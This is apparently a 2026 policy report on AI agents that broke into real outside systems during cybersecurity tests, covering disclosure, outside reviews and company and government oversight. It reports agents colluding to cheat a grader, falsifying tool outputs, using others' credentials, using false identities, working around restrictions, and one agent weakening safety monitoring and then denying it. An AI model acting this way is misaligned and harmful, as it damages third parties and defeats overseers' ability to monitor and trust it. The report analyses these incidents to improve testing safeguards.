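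Anthropic's figure for valid findings looks much better, with the outside firms confirming 94.2 percent of those they reviewed. But Anthropic engaged those firms, and the figure includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer may decide not to fix. Maintainers apply a stricter standard. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Overrated reports do harm even when the flaw is real, because a maintainer with a long queue has to decide what to read first.

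Skipping the outside review makes the problem worse. In October, Anthropic launched an opt-in scanner that leaves projects to check the findings themselves. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. They had not yet assessed the other nine. VulnCheck regards this as evidence against the 94.2 percent figure, but that figure covers only findings that people had reviewed, and curl is a single project, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of outside review.

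Several maintainers have told Anthropic they are severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Most have no team like PHP's. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises maintainers to reply to reports quickly, even if they have nothing to add yet, and its sample reply includes "I maintain this project in my spare time."

AI can also do some of the work it creates. The PHP team uses Daybreak Red, the most restricted tier of OpenAI's programme, to test whether a claimed attack works and to group reports that share a cause. A person still makes every decision about a report, sets the severity and writes or reviews every patch. The team accepts AI-written reports if the sender has reproduced the problem and understands it.

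The benefits are harder to count, because nobody can observe the attacks that a successful repair prevents. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. This could mean that the company exaggerated the danger, as VulnCheck suggests, or that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them.

PHP is the clearest example of a project that benefited from this testing. Its developers had known about the underlying problem for two years but had put off a difficult repair because nobody could show that it mattered. The audit showed that it did, and they fixed the flaw in ten weeks. They could do so because the foundation had money to pay several people to work on it full time. A project with one unpaid maintainer faces the same deadline without the staff to meet it, so the most useful programmes send engineers and draft repairs along with the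 findings.

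## Reporting and investigating a test that went wrong

Testers report the flaws their agents find in someone else's software. They also have to report when an agent breaks into someone else's computers during a test, often to an organisation that hasn't noticed anything wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had to report such break-ins in the summer of 2026.

### From stopping the test to publishing

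The tester should first stop every run that might share the fault, including runs that look normal. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, after finding signs of internet access but before identifying a break-in. After its alert on 28 July, AISI ended its runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

The tester then has to save the records before any person or agent can change them. The surviving copy of the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July dates from 20 July, when agents already had administrator access to the cluster that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues, who reviewed the incident for METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, think it unlikely that agents altered the board but could not rule it out.

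The model itself is also evidence. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and told the reviewers that its own researchers could not use it either. This was sensible containment, but it prevented experiments like Anthropic's. Anthropic replayed parts of its incidents with altered evidence, and the results changed its view of the cause. Keeping a locked-down copy that only investigators can run would avoid most of the conflict between containing a model and investigating it.

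Finding everyone affected can take several attempts. Anthropic's first review used an AI agent to search the transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. For its wider search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first ran a simple filter for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. This method would miss any incident that left no such signs.

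Notifying those affected can be difficult when the tester knows them only by an online address. Anthropic tried to notify three organisations on 27 July and had reached two by the time it wrote its public account. AISI's agent had interacted with strangers through their GitHub accounts, so AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and alert those users. OpenAI had to trace people whose exposed credentials its agents had found and used.

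An outside tester must also tell the model's developer, because other evaluators may be running the same model in a similar environment. OpenAI says Irregular notified it on 29 July and AISI notified it on 3 August, six days after AISI's alert and one day before AISI published. OpenAI plans to agree clearer notification rules with its evaluators. A tester may also have to inform a regulator or the police, depending on the country and what the agent did.

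OpenAI and Anthropic each published a short account first and a fuller one later. OpenAI's technical report came out on 26 August, five weeks after its first notice. The report is 37 pages long and the outside review published the same day is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic published its full assessment almost six weeks after its July account.

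### Who noticed first

| Case | Start of activity | Detection by the tester or developer | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Before publication | 4 August |

OpenAI's row begins with the break-in at Hugging Face, although the agents had been on the internet since 8 July. Anthropic's row covers the incidents it disclosed in July. In August, Anthropic found another case, which dated from January and so had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

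All three organisations acted within about a week of learning that a test had gone wrong. Most of the delay came before detection, which took from three days at AISI to at least twelve weeks at Anthropic.

In two of the cases, outsiders seem to have noticed the problem first. Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access by 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. When OpenAI called on 20 July, it could therefore tell Hugging Face only who was responsible. In the AISI case, the student probably challenged the malicious code before AISI's alert, because the agent was still running and had time to argue back and disguise its earlier work.

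The first two organisations that Anthropic reached about the break-ins it disclosed in July had not detected them. The package registry's automatic security systems removed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded, but nobody traced it back to the test. A tester that waits for complaints will therefore hear mainly from victims with good security, and is least likely to hear from those an agent can enter most easily.

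None of the three discoveries came from a monitor built to watch the test. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, OpenAI's security tool flagged odd account activity, and Anthropic searched old transcripts after reading about OpenAI's incident. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is mildly reassuring, but an initial scan can miss cases, as Anthropic's did.

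### Publishing before the analysis is finished

OpenAI's early notice helped in a way nobody had planned, by prompting Anthropic to begin its review two days later. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI had disclosed a different incident, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached a real website from one of Irregular's environments.

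Early accounts can also be wrong. In July, six days after identifying its first three incidents, Anthropic published an account that described the models as acting on a sincere belief that the internet was simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on Claude's own statements. The September assessment also contains harsher details. In July, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had tried "several different means" of getting money for a phone number. In September, it specified that the model had tried to use credentials for online payment processors.

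Waiting until September would have been worse, since the other companies would have started looking later. A better compromise is to publish quickly what the agent did and whom it affected, and to explain its motives only after someone has tested them. AISI came close to this in August. It described the agent's behaviour in detail but wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

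### The outside review of the OpenAI incident

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, whether they collaborated and whether they hid what they did. The questions covered 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how well the company investigated and repaired it. So the reviewers did not judge the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, although it fell within the period they reviewed.

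OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set couldn't show how many agents used the message board without attacking anyone. On the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen by searching only for use of the board. To check whether this set was complete, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the run that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

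They found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but wanted to help the group find a way to cheat the grader. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

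The reviewers also found that agents had falsified what a tool appeared to do or return in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A reader might have inferred less tampering from OpenAI's statement that no observed attempt had changed the logs its graders and monitors used, but the two accounts are compatible, because an intact log can still contain a false output. All the falsification the reviewers saw was small in scale, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic grader, not people. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that more skilful tampering would have been harder to spot.

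The largest limitation is that the reviewers delegated most of the analysis to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Sol made mistakes, and in one case missed a large amount of data. Its analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of whichever agent it was studying. Sol was the model behind about 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident, so the reviewers could not rule out that it misled them on purpose, though they saw no instance of this.

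Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that nothing it touched was real. Investigators can reduce this risk by giving an AI reviewer the tool results without the agent's commentary. Anthropic did this when it asked other copies of Mythos 5 whether the systems looked real.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the reviewers' private report had contained more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues were allowed to state whether any redaction mattered to their conclusions, and they report that none did beyond those marked in the text. They also admit they worried that a review could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and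 redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission is useful to readers because any evaluator that depends on companies for access has the same incentive to avoid discouraging them.

Some readers wanted the investigation to be more independent. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the method "would fail catastrophically" in a more serious case. Another conceded that the limits were surprising but noted that OpenAI had twice invited the reviewers back when their first data proved insufficient. The return visits improved the evidence, but they depended on OpenAI's goodwill because the original agreement provided for only two days.

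According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have outsiders lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. It says those outsiders should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR did not get this much access at OpenAI, where the reviewers could not run the main model and the question of how its behaviour arose in training was out of scope.

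### The reviews of Anthropic and AISI

METR's planned reviews of the Anthropic and AISI incidents do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. AISI was still working out the scope of its review when it published in August. By 9 September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. If the eight weeks had begun by then, they ended by 4 November.

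Anthropic's written terms are broader than OpenAI's were. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic also described plans to let METR run the relevant models, which would allow METR to repeat the replay experiments itself.

METR has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime, and the terms of that work indicate what to look for in the incident review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic gave METR much more access but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,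 to avoid helping other developers. Readers know how much of the argument is missing only because METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions.

### The disclosures of autumn 2026

The July and August incidents all happened in cybersecurity tests, but the autumn disclosures covered a wider range of work. By 16 October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Some of the problems OpenAI has described from those months arose in training. OpenAI also reports that on 26 May, agents in a separate research workload used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

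On 9 October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests it saw evaluations as a substantial part of the problem.

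On 20 October, ABC News reported a different kind of case, in which the agents had not been told to attack anything. Two OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

In its September assessment, Anthropic considered the behaviour in its incidents unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The autumn cases were mostly milder, and none shows Claude breaking into a company while doing office work. But they suggest that agents sometimes bypass restrictions without any instruction to attack, so a hacking exercise can't fully explain the behaviour.

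Two of the autumn cases drew complaints about late notice. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Information Age reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

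Companies usually measure how promptly they report a problem from when they discovered it, while the people affected count from when it happened. Anthropic gave notice on 27 July, three days after it had identified the break-ins, but at least one victim had been exposed since April. A developer can shorten that longer delay only by monitoring runs as they happen or searching old transcripts more often.

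### Were the models or the test settings at fault?

The organisations involved have explained the incidents differently, and Anthropic has changed its explanation. In July, Anthropic said its cases were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. On 31 August, it described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. By 9 September, it was calling the models' actions misaligned, though it still believed that a properly isolated environment would have prevented them.

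Irregular emphasises the role of the test environment. It says a human oversight led to a fictional company name matching a real domain. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular's statement that none of this was a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". AISI emphasises signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", though it accepts that its own choices partly enabled them. OpenAI regards the Hugging Face break-in as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

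The Next Web (2026) presents the disclosures as "one story about a single point of failure", meaning Irregular. That description fits the incidents in Irregular's environments, which affected models from three companies, but not the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a test OpenAI ran itself, or AISI's incident, which took place in AISI's own research environment.

What the agents had been told, and what connection they had, differed a great deal between the cases:

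| Tests | Internet connection | What the instructions said about limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Open by mistake | Denied that there was a connection and set no scope |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Named the target networks and some forbidden systems, with no rules for using the internet |
| OpenAI | Closed, until agents broke through | Allowed only one specified flaw and warned that other methods would fail |

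The operational explanation is strongest for the tests at Irregular, where the instructions were false and the connection was open. But it does not fully explain them, because Opus 4.7 continued after identifying its target as a real company, and Mythos 5 continued in replays with stronger evidence that its environment was real.

The settings explain much less of the agents' behavior at OpenAI. The sandbox had serious weaknesses and many of the tasks were impossible, but nobody had told the agents that the outside world was simulated, and their instructions prohibited what they did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents discussed the rule at length and went to great trouble to get around it. OpenAI's description of the break-in as a failure of alignment is therefore well supported. However, some agents may have taken messages from other agents as instructions, because OpenAI had trained its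 agents to collaborate in certain cases.

AISI's suggestion that the agent was deceptive is harder to assess. The agent used false identities and disguised code, which are deceptive in the ordinary sense. But it could only have meant to deceive real people if it believed they were real, and AISI's evidence on that is mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, its lies were closer to moves in a game. The maintainer would have suffered the same harm either way, so testers have to guard against this behaviour even when they don't know what the agent believed.

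The other cases are limited evidence of a general pattern of deceiving people. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence of its actions in the company's four incidents. OpenAI's agents did try to conceal evidence of what they had done, but in the examples the reviewers saw, they were trying to fool a grading program.

Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more informative than any of these labels. Different models behaved differently under the same conditions, both at AISI and in Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident. Models also behaved better when their settings changed, as OpenAI found with its product's harness and Anthropic found when it gave Opus 4.7 clues that the attack was unauthorised. Both the model and the settings therefore matter, and changing either might have been enough to prevent most of these incidents.

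Training complicates the division further. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on the AISI and OpenAI incidents, that model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't show that they did so in July, because another AI model simulated all the tool results and the training was far more concentrated than usual.

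Flawed environments do get into ordinary training, however. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments it was using for problems including broken tasks and rewards for cheating. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automatic checks as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to its incidents. If so, some of the model's apparent faults came from flawed training environments that people at the company had approved.

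## Who approves a test inside a company and at its contractors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company must do about them. These frameworks are a main reason for running cybersecurity tests, but they contain much less about who may approve a particular test, including its network connection and any safeguards switched off.

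### Cyber thresholds in the three frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches High before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it plans no release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

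In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The threshold did not rule out a release, and OpenAI later released Astra with stronger safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. But OpenAI still uses the thresholds, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, from November 2026, includes evaluations for the Critical cyber level.

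Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, has no cyber threshold. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. The two tiers of offensive risk that Anthropic used for Claude Mythos 5.1 are separate from these thresholds.

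Anthropic still acts on cyber risk. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company postponed a release because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and that it feared the model might be misused or take unauthorised actions such as hacking. The missing threshold matters mainly to outsiders, who can check a company's conduct against a standard only if the company published it beforehand.

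At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Those two bodies have to approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks.

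Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1, lists cyber among the risks of misuse and sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning evaluations" as the core of its risk assessment. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to identify less extreme risks sooner. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body must approve a written safety argument before the general release of a model that reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, is positive about the new levels but describes the governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on internal judgement.

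### The test comes before the rating

A company needs test results to rate a model, so it has to choose the precautions for a test before it knows how dangerous the model is. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical for cybersecurity, so the strictest rule in its framework, which covers safeguards during development, did not apply to those agents. OpenAI rated Astra Critical seven weeks later.

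The agents in July also ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document on the company's legal duties, applies to models it has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. The framework probably wouldn't cover a model used only in research. It would be safer to contain every new model as if it had reached the next threshold, until a test shows that it hasn't.

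Release decisions are also made far above the people who run the tests, but on 27 June on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Senior managers can't approve thousands of runs one by one, but they can approve a type of test on stated conditions. That approval should lapse whenever the model, the sandbox or the network changes, because any of these changes can invalidate the original reasoning.

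### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release. 日本時事新聞 summarises the main protections at each stage:

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments for training and testing | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Outside isolation, with access to the internet, staff messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
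| Release | Products open to people and organisations outside the company | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse afterwards |

Before an OpenAI model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The Safety Advisory Group can examine the decisions at each stage.

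OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Research models have not finished their safety training, they sometimes work in far larger groups than customers use, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. OpenAI describes letting staff use a model as a major change in risk. Before that happens, testers look for specific failures, such as getting around security limits, and replay recorded staff coding sessions to see how the new model would behave.

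Staff use can also reveal problems that tests miss. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover that its model for long tasks misbehaved until employees had begun using it. This supports having a middle stage, but also means that passing the tests is limited evidence of safety.

Anthropic has a similar review before internal deployment, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on it. Johnson reports that the company later limited staff use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

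These reviews protect employees and customers from a model that has tested badly. They do less to protect people whom the test itself could harm, because cyber tests take place before the review, in the research stage, and often with classifiers off. During those tests, outsiders' safety depends on the test's isolation and on whoever approved it.

### Safety cases

A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation.

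OpenAI wrote these guidelines for training, but a cyber test raises much the same questions. Suppose a company wants an agent to attack the file server in a closed range. With a checklist, someone might only confirm that the internet is off. In a safety case, the company would claim that the agent cannot affect anyone outside the range, list the ways that claim could be false, and give evidence against each one, such as failed attempts to connect to outside systems from every machine in the range. A reviewer could then look for the weakest step in the argument.

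The weakest point in OpenAI's July test was the shared package service, which every sandbox could contact. A good reviewer might have noticed this, though it is easier to see in hindsight. People who write a safety case can miss the same problems as the people who built the system, so the reviewer should come from another team or organisation.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. In September, it was still writing the framework that would turn these practices into rules.

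### The pauses of August and September

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest model it planned to release, and said it was holding back its largest planned training run. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

In the second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. The pause followed the incident in which a research model contacted an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 attributes the incident to a configuration fault in the training environment. During the pause, OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. In July, by contrast, it had restarted its cyber tests before it understood what had gone wrong.

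On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI announced that it was delaying another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

These decisions are good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a delay for safety. But both pauses followed a serious incident, and OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume. A company also learns nothing new about how dangerous its models are while its evaluations are paused.

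### What a developer and an evaluator have to settle

An outside test needs approval from two organisations. In August 2026, OpenAI listed the subjects it would review in its arrangements with evaluators, and Irregular has since added the sharing of transcripts. Neither has published model terms, but the incidents suggest what an agreement would have to answer:

| Subject | Questions for the agreement |
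|---|---|
| Scope | Which addresses may the agents attack, and who has checked that they belong to the test? |
| Internet access | Who can request it, who can grant it, and who tries the connection before the first run? |
| Lowered safeguards | Which filters are off, and what will stop the agent in their place? |
| Credentials | Who issues each password or key, and who cancels it afterwards? |
| Monitoring | Who watches the runs while they are in progress? |
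| Stop conditions | Which events end the test, and can either side end it alone? |
| Notice of incidents | How soon must each side tell the other, and who informs the victims? |
| Transcripts | Who keeps them, who can read them, and who else may receive them? |

One decision should cover both internet access and lowered safeguards, as the AISI incident showed. If one organisation approves removing the filters and another approves the internet connection, each may assume that the other's safeguard is still in place.

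Monitoring also needs both the evaluator and the developer. Irregular reports that a useful monitor has to account for how each test is designed. The evaluator has that information, but the developer knows the model and may hold records of its reasoning that the evaluator can't see.

Transcripts are sensitive because they can reveal an unreleased model's reasoning, an evaluator's secret tasks, and data that an agent took from a victim. Irregular therefore wants a framework for sharing them in place before anything goes wrong, because otherwise an investigation has to wait while lawyers negotiate. Giving a second organisation access to them is valuable, since Anthropic uncovered the break-ins from Irregular's environments by searching its own transcripts.

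### When each side relied on the other

Anthropic believed the connection at Irregular was closed when it was open, which shows what can happen when nobody settles these questions. Either company could have found the error by trying the connection, but apparently neither was clearly responsible for doing so.

The arrangement also made the error harder to discover. Each developer could examine only its own models' runs, and only Irregular could see that several customers shared the same faulty environment. OpenAI learned of the problem two days after Anthropic reported it to Irregular. An evaluator's contracts should therefore let it warn all its customers at once about a fault, without revealing whose model exposed it.

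Irregular has promised clearer documentation, more manual review and an internal team to challenge its beliefs about containment. Clearer documentation would help, but two companies can sign the same document and both be wrong. It would be safer for the developer to withhold the model until it has seen the evaluator demonstrate that the network is closed. The evaluator knows the network best, and the developer can stop the test by not granting access.

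Deadlines make such checks harder. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and the runs that led to break-ins at Irregular lasted up to about 34 hours. If a fault shows up late in such a run, the evaluator may not have time to repair the environment and start again. It then has to either report a flawed result or delay a customer's launch.

An extra day for checking would be short compared with the delays developers have since accepted. It would add about 2 percent to Anthropic's six-week postponement.

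### Companies as judges of their own tests

The best argument for self-governance is that a developer's staff know how its systems fit together. They can also test a model before anyone outside has it and stop a run without asking a court or a regulator. OpenAI's staff could trace the June scanning to a particular test, which might have been impossible for an outsider who saw only the network traffic.

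That example is also a warning, because the staff who identified the source let the test continue. A company that judges its own tests has launch dates to meet and decides how much an incident should count against it. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded to its cyber incidents by raising one risk rating from "very low" to "low". The increase may well have been the right size, but Anthropic was judging its own tests when it chose it.

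Anthropic and OpenAI both give their employees some power to object. At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full risk reports, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. At OpenAI, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. These measures could expose problems that a manager would prefer to ignore, but they depend on someone inside recognising the problem, and nobody at Irregular knew that the connection was open.

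Anthropic's policy also provides for outside review of its risk reports and gives reviewers 30 days to comment. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. These standards don't apply to the contractors that run cyber tests, and a specialist whose customers are nearly all AI developers might not meet them. The review is compulsory only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, or if the Trust asks for one. A model's hacking ability doesn't make the review compulsory. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

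In November, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

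Unlike a contractor with three days, evaluators who work inside a company for months have time to learn its systems. They could also question a test before it starts instead of reviewing the damage afterwards. But they need the company's permission to work there. METR is on both lists, which suggests that few organisations can do this work, so a mistake in METR's methods could affect more than one developer, as Irregular's mistake did.

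### The search for a common standard

Companies have an incentive to be less careful than they would like. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and more careful ones would lose influence. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its remaining promises to delay apply to models that can automate AI research, and they mostly depend on what competitors are doing.

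That argument is much weaker when applied to the safety of a test. A company that pauses a whole training programme can lose its lead, but checking a network connection takes hours, and a developer can do it without its rivals' agreement. A common standard would still help evaluators, who may otherwise have to meet different rules for each customer under the same short deadline.

By early December 2026, developers and evaluators still seemed to be discussing such a standard rather than using one. Irregular had promised a white paper on running cyber tests securely, without giving a date, and OpenAI had agreed to take part. In August, OpenAI said it would bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers within weeks. In September, it announced a voluntary effort on standards with other laboratories. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still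 cited the company's own incidents as proof that the industry needed stronger standards. METR's published isolation rules are a usable starting point, but they describe one organisation's platform.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the latest proposal, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before taking models past agreed limits. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has left open where the limit would be and how a developer would pass the check. Even if OpenAI's competitors accepted the plan, it would govern only how capable a model may become, so an evaluator would still have to agree with each customer on whether a test had internet access.

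## What governments require and what they test themselves

Governments test AI models, make rules for the companies that test them, and can act against anyone who breaks those rules or the criminal law. One agency can do more than one of these jobs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, publishes guidance on handling AI incidents and includes CAISI, which tests models for the US government.

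### Testing with the developer's permission

CAISI tests commercial models under agreements with their developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, these agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first to beat China.

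An executive order then offered US national security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that participation is voluntary and that the government cannot approve or block a launch. Even so, 30 days would be much better than the 48 to 72 hours Irregular usually gets, because it would leave time to check that a test environment is closed and to start again if it isn't.

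The UK's AISI also depends on developers' consent. Developers give it early access to their models, and some let it disable their classifiers, but they could stop.

Neither institute can require a developer to hand over a model, explain how it trained the model, wait for the test results or act on them. Neither can require a report when one of the developer's own tests goes wrong. Developers still have reasons to cooperate, since a government tester may know about threats that a company doesn't, and a good result reassures customers. But a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to refuse, and these arrangements give the government no recourse if it does.

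### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the model and its infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

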